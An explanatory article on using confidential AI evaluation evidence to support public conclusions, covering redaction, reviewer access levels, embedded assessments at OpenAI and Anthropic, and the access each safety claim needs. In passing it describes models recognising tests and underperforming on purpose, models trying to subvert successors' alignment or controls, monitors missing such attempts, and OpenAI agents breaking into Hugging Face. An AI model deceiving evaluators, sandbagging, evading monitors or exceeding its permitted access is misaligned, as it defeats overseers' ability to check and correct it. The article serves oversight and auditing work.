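# Using confidential AI evaluation evidence to support public conclusions

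## What is a public conclusion from confidential evidence?

A public conclusion from confidential evidence is a published statement about an AI system, or about the company that built it, based on evidence the public cannot see. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the Claude and GPT models, make many such statements. They test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the safeguards against such help work, then publish their conclusions. The test questions, the model's answers and the internal memos mostly stay inside the company, though a few outsiders may get to read some of them.

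Suppose an AI developer announces that its newest model gives no serious help to an amateur who wants to make a dangerous virus. Virologists wrote 200 questions about the steps where amateurs usually get stuck, and the model got most of them wrong. The developer won't publish the questions and answers because they would help an amateur get past those steps. Instead, it shows everything to an outside biologist, who promises to keep the questions secret, reviews the material for two weeks and publishes a one-page statement agreeing with the developer. The public then has to decide how much to believe the two statements without seeing the questions.

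Real cases resemble this one. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The published conclusion isn't always reassuring. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stronger protections because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its best model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

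### The chain from evidence to claim

The developer's announcement is the last step in a process that starts with raw evidence (the questions and the model's answers). The developer's staff turn the answers into a score and the score into a judgement about risk. A reviewer, meaning a person or organisation outside the developer, examines some or all of this. Somebody then writes a sentence for the public. Readers see only that sentence, and a failure at any earlier step makes it unreliable.

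Raw evidence can be incomplete even when no one has lied. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap before, and it retroactively raised its risk rating for already known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the affected conversations came from contractors, and that Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every human message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model.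 Staff read the 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the harm was probably small. But a reviewer reading the previous report line by line could hardly have caught the gap, because Anthropic did not know about it when it wrote that report.

Analysis can fail even when the evidence is complete. Questions about viruses test knowledge, but growing a virus also takes practical skill. In its guidance on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, advises reviewers to ask whether a weapons test captures the ability to make a weapon or just general microbiology. Small samples can also mislead. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range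 of scores to expect from similar sets of questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model with 87 right answers may be no better.

Bad reasoning is another problem. The Frontier Model Forum's list of common flaws includes treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, selecting only supportive data, and underestimating attackers' capabilities. The first is a real danger for the virus announcement. If the developer's staff failed to get good answers from the model, the model may be unable to give them, or the staff may have asked badly.

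Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read additional non-public material and disagreed with the argument. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR did not call the conclusion false, and the risk may well be very low even if Anthropic failed to show it. Two months earlier, METR had responded more favorably to a different Anthropic report, on the risk that a model would sabotage its users or developers. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the evidence "generally clearly represented", with room for more analysis in places.

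A public conclusion also depends on the reviewer, who can make mistakes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had six days on site in total. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. To their credit, the investigators disclosed this in their report. Knowing about the six days and the AI agents lets readers discount the findings accordingly, which they couldn't do if they were told only that "independent investigators examined the incident".

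The last step from evidence to public conclusion is the wording, which can overstate what the reviewer found. A finding that "the model answered most of these 200 questions wrongly in March" can become "the model cannot help anyone make a virus" in the press release. Even an accurate conclusion can mislead within days or weeks, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

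A number can mislead readers who don't know what it covers. After Anthropic disclosed security incidents involving its models, it reported having reviewed 141,006 runs. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked in a follow-up letter which period, models and types of test those runs came from, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three known incidents were the only ones. These are fair questions, because a count as large as 141,006 can sound exhaustive even if it is only a tenth of the total.

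The cure for this kind of failure is a bounded claim, one that states the system, date, tests, access and assumptions to which it applies, and goes no further. For the imaginary biologist it might read: "I read all 200 questions and the March model's answers, I ran no tests of my own, and I agree that these answers would not help an amateur." It's less quotable, and it gives the reader something to hold the biologist to. (Brundage and colleagues would add a graded level of assurance to such a statement.)

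### Documents and roles

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. The 200 questions are an evaluation. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, for instance that the model got the score the developer reported. They use "assessment" for work that involves evaluation or verification. They reserve "audit" for a systematic examination in which a qualified party uses evidence to determine whether an organisation's claims are accurate or whether it meets a standard.

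Outside review covers all such work by people outside the developer, and its strength varies considerably. The imaginary biologist reads what the developer did and says whether it holds up, which the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation. A second biologist who wrote new questions and put them to the model would be testing robustness. The Forum also counts outside specialists who help the developer design its own tests, which it calls supplementation. Their work may be excellent, but it is more a help to the developer than a check on it. "Outside experts" in a press release may refer to any of these people.

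Some reviewers now spend weeks or months working inside the company they are assessing, in what developers and reviewers call an embedded assessment. Transluce, a research lab, has agreed to put staff on site at OpenAI for six weeks to examine the company's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Developers publish two main kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model and describes how it behaves, the tests it went through and the risks the developer found. A risk report is longer and uses evidence to argue how much danger the developer's systems pose. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers February to July and is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is. The contents list of one Anthropic risk report shows the order of the argument. The chapter on novel chemical and biological weapons starts with a threat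 model (an account of who might do what harm, and how), then covers the models concerned, their current abilities and use, and the company's countermeasures, before giving an overall assessment of risk.

Anthropic tried out the format in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that a deployed model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company published two reviews alongside it, one internal and one by METR. Outside review isn't automatic, though. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an external review of Anthropic's risk report, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report when the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The SecureBio review of one chapter became known in October.

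Redaction is the removal of material from a document before publication. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for redacting text: it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), released a few months earlier, leaves out proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". The last ground is much weaker than the other two, because an unfinished analysis does not help attackers. It may be wrong, which is a decent reason to label it as unfinished, or publishing it may embarrass the company.

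A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which the reviewer promises to keep secret what the developer shows them. Without one, most reviewers would see very little. For the most sensitive items, Brundage and colleagues suggest a strict version that lets only part of the reviewing team see them, and only on the company's premises. But these contracts can also restrict what the reviewer publishes. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one contract Reuters saw can bar a reviewer from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The two sides have been arguing over who gets the final say on redactions.

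The contracts protect what outside reviewers are shown. OpenAI says that, depending on the job, it gives reviewers access to model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with the researchers and engineers responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that one reviewer, Apollo Research, will get records of flagged behaviour and of the interventions that followed. The protected material also includes transcripts, test items and internal reports.

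These kinds of evidence don't all prove the same amount. A transcript is a direct record of what a model did on one occasion. An internal report is an employee's interpretation of many such occasions, and it can reflect that employee's blind spots. Of these, only checkpoints let a reviewer run a new test and get a result nobody at the company has seen. Conversations can reveal information that nobody wrote down.

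### Reasons for secrecy

Developers, reviewers and governments give roughly six reasons for keeping evaluation evidence confidential. For each reason, it helps to ask whether disclosing the result would cause harm, or only disclosing the detail behind it. For example, "The model failed most of the 200 questions" is a result, while the questions themselves are detail. A good reason for withholding the detail very often doesn't justify withholding the result.

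In the virus case, the evidence is confidential because it contains hazardous information. Some test sets contain detailed questions and answers on how to make weapons or attack computer systems, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute thinks nobody can safely release these to the public. It wants the people who ran the test to publish how they built and validated the set, along with a general description and perhaps some invented examples. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends something similar. It would give the public the research question, an outline of the method, the main findings, the limitations and a sample question with any hazardous part, such as the name of the virus, blacked out. It would share complete threat models only with trusted networks, which might include government agencies and other developers. The hazard therefore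 justifies withholding the details but not the main findings, although the Forum allows an exception when a main finding itself confirms a specific new biological threat.

The same brief reports an argument that is relevant to the virus announcement. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model *lacks* an ability. If the claim is true, the model's failed answers contain little that could hurt anyone, and outsiders need to see them to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. The answer key would stay secret. When a model is found to be dangerous, the Forum says, researchers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level. Readers should therefore expect the least detail about the most dangerous results, and be more suspicious of a report with little detail when its findings are reassuring.

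Publication can also spoil a test. Developers train their models on large amounts of public text, which may come to include a published test. A high score then shows only that the model has seen the answers. Test authors sometimes plant a marker string in the published file so that they can detect this later, but keeping public text out of training data is hard. Worse, a developer can use a released test to generate thousands of similar practice questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute concludes that test authors must withhold a large proportion of a test, not just a small sample. They can still publish the score immediately, and once everybody has stopped using the test, they no longer have this reason to withhold it.

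Security weaknesses are harder to report publicly because the finding itself can be dangerous. If testers find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards, a full write-up would show attackers how to do the same. Even "model X has an unfixed hole in its virology safeguards" could help them work out where to look. The Frontier Model Forum would share specific vulnerabilities only with those who need to know until the developer has patched them or a set time, such as twelve months, has passed. That seems right, but it justifies only delaying disclosure. Once the hole is closed, the developer can say that it existed and for how long. Anthropic's risk report, whose contents are listed above, has a section on how available highly effective universal jailbreaks are and how the company has dealt with them, so a developer can evidently write about jailbreaks without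 revealing how to carry them out.

Trade secrets cause the most friction. Reuters reported that Anthropic gives six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, but keeps the model's architecture off limits. A test result is hardly ever a trade secret, because rivals would learn nothing about how to build a model from hearing that it failed 200 virology questions. But the explanation for a result may be one. If a new training method made the model much better at biology, the method is commercially valuable, and it is also why last year's reassuring tests no longer apply. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge risk. Partial disclosure sometimes avoids this problem. The Frontier Model Forum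 wants training data to stay private but suggests that developers could announce that they had left out certain data, such as virology data.

Personal data is an easier case. People type private things into chatbots, and Anthropic doesn't share customer data with METR, but counts can usually replace the conversations themselves. Anthropic's figures about the contractor chats (1,197 transcripts flagged, 62 left after setting aside the explained ones, no clearly concerning misuse) report a result without exposing any contractor. However, readers can't judge those 62 for themselves, and must rely on Anthropic's model to have flagged the transcripts and Anthropic's staff to have read them. Having an outside reviewer read the same 62 under a confidentiality agreement would solve most of this problem.

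When a state classifies evidence, even the developer may not have access to it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside assessment can be particularly helpful in classified areas, where the developer may lack the necessary data or expertise. For example, a government laboratory might check a model's answers about nuclear weapons against secret knowledge. It can't publish the questions, and a precise result might be secret too, since announcing that the model got a certain fact right would confirm the fact. Classification is the only one of the six reasons for confidentiality that can keep a result secret indefinitely. The laboratory can usually publish only something general, for instance that the government tested the model and the developer then fixed a problem. Brundage and colleagues report this much about pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes.

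Governments haven't settled what information to share with each other, let alone with the public. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should share some categories of information with their allied counterparts, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. UK AISI still lists what to share among the open questions from discussions between the allied institutes and industry.

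### Why publication is not enough, and why secrecy is suspect

Brundage and colleagues defend relying on confidential evidence. They argue that many details about safety and security are legitimately secret, and that most people couldn't interpret them anyway. Testing the public product from outside can miss serious risks, because a developer may use its most dangerous system only internally or sell a version with fewer safeguards to selected customers. Future systems may also deceive their testers or underperform on purpose, which would make their visible output even less informative. Other industries already rely on confidential evidence. For example, financial auditors examine a company's private records and publish a conclusion, which investors rely on without seeing the records.

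This argument is partly persuasive. If the developer in the virus case published everything, a lay reader would face 200 technical questions and have to ask a biologist what they meant. The reader would be trusting an expert either way, but publication would let any biologist object, rather than only the one chosen for a confidential review.

One objection is that a developer under commercial pressure decides what is too sensitive to publish, and facts that would embarrass it sit in the same files as facts that would help a terrorist. Brundage and colleagues concede much of this. They write that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of reviews that use non-public material. Mother Jones found that in OpenAI's new programme of embedded assessments, the company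 in many cases approves each member of the reviewing team and can choose which employees they talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that conversations with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots". Choosing the employees therefore gives the company some influence over which blind spots are found.

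None of that shows that a particular developer has hidden a particular fact, and Anthropic disclosed the problem with the contractor chats even though it must have disliked doing so. But the public learned of the gap because Anthropic found it and chose to report it, and outsiders can't count the cases where a company chose not to report what it found.

The sceptics have their strongest case when a developer withholds a result. Four of the six reasons for confidentiality almost never justify that, a security weakness justifies it only until someone fixes the weakness, and only a government can invoke classification. When a developer withholds only detail, someone has to read the redacted text to tell whether it contains a recipe, a trade secret, an embarrassment or some of each. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions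 were appropriate.

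## What must a reviewer be able to see?

What a reviewer must see depends on the claim. Anyone can check that a chatbot refuses to discuss smallpox by asking it about smallpox. To check that a company has never lost control of a model, a reviewer would need a large share of the company's records, and might still be unable to tell. Reading a report in full, as METR did with Anthropic's pilot report, doesn't show whether the tests behind it were good or whether the company left something out.

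### From the public product to the company's staff

The shallowest access is the kind every customer has. The biologist in the virus example could put the 200 questions to the released model at home and accurately report that in March it refused to answer them, but the refusals wouldn't show that the model doesn't know the answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails can hide what a model is capable of, and that usage caps may leave the reviewer with too few answers for a statistically significant result.

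Reviewers should test a claim about the safeguards themselves on the released version, but those who work before the launch may not get it. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with its model GPT-5.5, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, could not properly test that final version. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own statement that the jailbreaks were blocked.

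Developers can also give reviewers a "helpful-only" model, which answers requests that the public version would refuse, and switch off the classifiers around it. If that model also fails most of the 200 questions, the biologist has decent evidence that it lacks the knowledge. But the biologist can't tell from this test whether the public version's safeguards work, because the test ran without them.

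A model can also fail a test because it didn't try. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer who reads it can often tell a real failure from a refusal or deliberate underperformance. So the biologist might report that the model attempted the questions about growing the virus and got the steps wrong. The written reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model mistook the test for real use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that down. If it is capable of deception, it could then behave well in the test and differently once the developer deploys it.

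Reviewers ask for access to a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the values it computes while working on a particular input. With both, a reviewer can steer the model by changing its activations while it runs, and check whether it still behaves well. A reviewer who can also train the model further could support a claim about theft, for instance that criminals who stole the weights and trained them on virology papers would still get little help. But the weights don't record what people have done with the model, so a reviewer with only this access couldn't confirm that it had never misbehaved inside the company.

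Training records include the data, the rewards the model received, transcripts of its attempts, and checkpoints. They can support the claim that a particular training run didn't reward deception. They can't show that the finished model is honest, because later training may have changed it. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints before deployment since GPT-4. These tests are useful, but they don't show how the company made the checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that a model whose aims differ from its developer's might do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by trying to corrupt its own successor.

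Many risks depend as much on the company's conduct as on the model, and incident reports, monitoring logs and memos provide evidence of that conduct. A reviewer can use them to check whether the company investigated the alarms it received, as its own rules required. Claims that nothing else went wrong are harder to verify because problems can go unnoticed, as a gap in Anthropic's classifiers did.

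Reviewers can also interview employees. An interview can support the claim that the monitoring team knew of no unreported incident, but it can't establish that there was none, because employees forget things, don't know everything and may withhold information to protect their jobs. Interviews are most useful when they give the reviewer something to check in the records.

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in lacked several of these kinds of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that the three investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Citing the New York Times, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected in a letter to OpenAI that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week of the operation. The investigators could describe what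 the agents did that week, but they had little basis for saying whether the agents had done similar things in other weeks or whether the same model would do it again.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary for describing outside evaluators' access, partly because the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They distinguish three things a developer can give evaluators more or less of: access to the model, information about it, and time.

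A reviewer's access to the model is commonly described as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the reviewer sends questions and reads the answers, sometimes along with the reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including activations and the ability to train the model further. The reviewer can also be given information about the training data, the company's own test results, how it deploys the model and the details of its safeguards. The time allowed for review ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days.

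Charnock and colleagues then combine these into three access levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. They think it may suit a minor update to an existing model, or a new model that poses little risk.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capabilities.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. It may suit a model that is a step-change from earlier ones, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

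They believe the levels correspond to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. That makes AL1, the lowest level, "best practice", which is too favorable a description.

Deeper access mainly helps reviewers avoid missing a model's dangerous abilities. It can also help them correct false alarms, because a reviewer with time to rerun a test may find that a worrying result was a fluke. But reviewers often lack that time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is hardly enough to design a new test, find out what is wrong with it and run it again.

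Giving reviewers this access creates problems for developers. Staff have to supervise the reviewers, a long review can delay a release, and someone can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture even from log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can probably handle these problems. They may well be right, since developers already invite outside testers when no law requires it.

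The levels are most useful for claims about what a model can do, because the researchers designed them for tests of dangerous capabilities. They are less useful for claims about the company, since a reviewer with the complete weights and a month to study them might still not know whether anyone at the company reads the monitoring alerts.

### How much deeper access helps

In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals, and how that compares with the gains from more data (queries to the model) or more computing power.

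They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that uses information about another model to answer a question about it. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries, and how many of the model's layers the probe could see, starting from the output and working inward. For each combination, they recorded the best score any probe design achieved. Combinations with equal scores lie on a curve. If a probe with many queries and no access to internal layers scores as well as one with few queries and access to several layers, the auditor can trade queries and layer access against each other.

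The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves loans for 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 15 percentage points. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are models that sort cases into two classes, and pushed some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. The probe got between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate, had between 500 and 200,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and was scored on its average error. On this task, data and computing power affected the results more than access did. That makes sense, because anyone who can query a model enough times can measure a gap between averages from outside.

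The second task is closer to the worry about confidential evidence. A dishonest developer might give the auditor the model's answer to a different input from the one requested. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers and gave the probe between 1 and 1,400 queries per model, with up to 100,000 parameters. They scored the probe on how well it distinguished honest answers from swapped ones. Access to the model was decisive, and access to the early layers, those nearest the input, helped most.

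The third task used four large language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe with 1,200 to 30,000 parameters had to classify replies as lies or not after 100 to 3,000 queries per model. The auditor's access to a first hidden layer was crucial, and access to further layers mattered much less. More data and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lie that were not in the probe's training data, more access didn't always help, but more computing power still did.

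Negotiators can use these results when a developer refuses to reveal a model's internals. An auditor who only wants a fairness estimate could ask for more queries instead and lose little. More queries would be a poor substitute for an auditor who suspects the developer of tampering with the answers.

I wouldn't apply the exact trade-offs to a real review of a frontier model, though. The classifiers in the first two tasks are tiny, and the probes learned from thousands of correctly labeled examples, which a real auditor would rarely have. Goyal and colleagues also say that cleverer methods might do better with the same resources. They varied only internals, queries and computing power, but they note that others could extend the method to documents and logs, which matter a lot in practice. They cite an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its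 hidden objective, while a team that could only query it did not.

### The terms of OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that would carry out embedded assessments. The terms differ so much that a reader learns very little from the word "embedded" alone.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the most detailed arrangement, in which six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine training, tests and OpenAI's internal use of its models for signs that the models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment or the controls on them. They will also study whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable.

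OpenAI agreed to give Apollo relevant code, datasets and results from reinforcement learning runs. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries things and gets rewards for doing them well. Apollo can see the rewards and the available reasoning, and can query checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But the access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

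Apollo's team may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's report on Boise State Public Radio. That rule might deter employees from raising concerns with the assessors. The team also has to work on OpenAI's equipment, and OpenAI can redact confidential information from what Apollo publishes.

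METR has a narrower job but more freedom within it. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can query the relevant checkpoints and read transcripts from training and testing, along with the run's monitoring records. The terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* on his blog thezvi, let METR set its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, which would examine the monitors themselves.

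In its six-week assessment, Transluce studies OpenAI's tests more than OpenAI's models. It gets access to selected public and unreleased models, the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main training, the test results, documents from the company's safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough), and researchers who can explain this material. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. That information seems to me more important than much of what the first assessment covers, because even an excellent test changes nothing if the company releases the model whatever the result.

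Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Its researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training, help debug them and improve their alignment. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, which puts it closest to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, since "deep access" could mean almost anything.

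Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that none of the four gets access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other. She also thought that only two of the four would really be able to talk to employees.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

These terms disappointed people mainly because of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, he said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". He didn't define the phrase, which could still allow some limits, since few employees of a large company can open every file.

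METR gave a more exact standard in its October proposal for assessing the alignment of unreleased models. Its researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR wanted to survey misalignment broadly, including by analyzing internal incidents, to learn how badly a developer's AI agents could plausibly behave. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the pilot's scope was "less expansive" than what METR had proposed.

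The pilots fall well short of METR's standard. An OpenAI researcher studying deception could message whoever had built the training environment, but an Apollo researcher studying the same thing has to find out who that was, ask for the person's name to be added to a list, and wait. A researcher on staff could also follow a surprising result from one training run into another, whereas METR's first assessment is limited to a single run.

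Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected most strongly. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain over small improvements to their access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Another, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Fired employees may bear a grudge, but Transluce, which has no obvious reason to, also said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which I find more serious than the missing Slack.

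OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for "key, relevant and timely safety claims".

Part of this is reasonable. There is no settled standard, a pilot is a sensible way to develop one, and supporting a narrow claim doesn't require access to the whole company. But there was no standard when Altman made his promise either. And if the company narrows the question along with the access, the assessors may answer it well without addressing the main worry.

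The argument extended to Apollo's own pilot in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo had said earlier that the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

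Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were continuing. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, the transcripts and the monitors, that they had contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused. OpenAI also didn't specify which part of Meinke's statement was wrong.

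Outsiders can't yet tell how much of this is refusal and how much is slow negotiation. Both accounts could be true, since the company's largest training run is still only one run. If Apollo sees only part of one model's training, it could responsibly say that this part didn't reward subversion, but not that OpenAI's models don't attempt subversion during internal use, which is another claim it set out to assess.

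Employee-level access wouldn't settle everything. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to it, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs still objected, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that they would face an employee's volume of documents and spend most of their capacity keeping up. He has a point, because reviewers with permission to open a million files may have time to read only a thousand. The number of reviewers and the length of their stay therefore limit the conclusions a review can support as much as the list of things they may see.

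### The least access each claim needs

The table lists the minimum access a reviewer should have before making each claim. A reviewer with that access could still get the answer wrong.

| Public claim | Least access needed | Why less won't do |
|---|---|---|
| The product refuses these dangerous requests | Queries to the released model in its final configuration | Safeguards can change between the test and the launch |
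| The model can't give serious help with this task | A version without safeguards, its visible reasoning, and time to rerun tests | A refusal or a badly put question can look like ignorance |
| Thieves who retrained the model would still get little help | White-box access, including further training | Queries don't show what more training would bring out |
| The model isn't behaving well only because it has noticed the test | Visible reasoning and activations | A model may recognise a test without writing that down |
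| Training didn't reward deception | Data, rewards, transcripts and checkpoints for every run the claim covers | The finished model doesn't reveal how the company trained it |
| Monitoring found no attempt at subversion during internal use | Monitoring records for the whole period, samples of unflagged activity, and tests of the monitors | A monitor that misses things also produces a clean record |
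| The company followed its own safety rules | Internal documents, plus interviews with staff whom the reviewer chooses | Written rules don't show what people did |
| The redactions don't change the report's conclusion | The complete unredacted report | Nobody can judge a passage without reading it |

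## Who should review, and how are conflicts of interest controlled?

A reviewer with all the access needed to check a claim may still lack the skill to use it, or may have reasons to go easy on the developer. Readers can seldom detect either problem from the published conclusion, so they need to know who the reviewer is, who chose them and who pays them.

### What qualifies a reviewer

A good reviewer understands the hazard, knows how to test AI models, has clearance to see the evidence, and has enough staff and time to get through it. The biologist in the virus example would notice if the model's instructions skipped the step where amateurs usually fail, but may not realise that a better prompt would have got a better answer. A professional model tester would think of that, but might mistake a fluent, useless recipe for a dangerous one.

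Different parts of a review also need different people. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers' risk assessment as having two stages, one for what a model can do and one for whether the mitigations work. A virologist should take part in the first stage, while someone whose job is bypassing filters should do most of the second.

A reviewer with expertise in the hazard can also judge what is too dangerous to publish without relying on the developer's word. An organisation with no biologists would find it hard to dispute a developer's claim that a paragraph was hazardous. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August report, makes this judgement by checking material against the BioTIER refusal set, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both.

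Clearance can mean a government security clearance, but for most evidence it means that the developer has vetted the reviewer. Anthropic's trouble with its contractors shows why vetting matters. About 50,000 people could use its models without the bioweapon filters, and the outside vendors that vetted them often did so badly. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that before April 2026, someone seeking to do harm could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. A red-teaming job would have given them access to the models without those filters. So a developer has good reason to screen the people who test its models, even though screening also gives it a say in who reviews it.

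Staff and time are often the scarcest resources in a review. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in initially got only two days on site, though OpenAI later invited them back twice. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI agents they used for analysis often produced output that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With a larger team, the investigators could have read more of the material themselves.

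One organisation rarely has all four because they tend to develop in different places. Experts on viruses mostly work in universities, government laboratories and small nonprofits. People learn to test frontier models at the developers, or at the few labs that work closely with them. Governments control security clearances. Big consulting firms can find hundreds of staff, but they are also the most likely to have other business with a developer.

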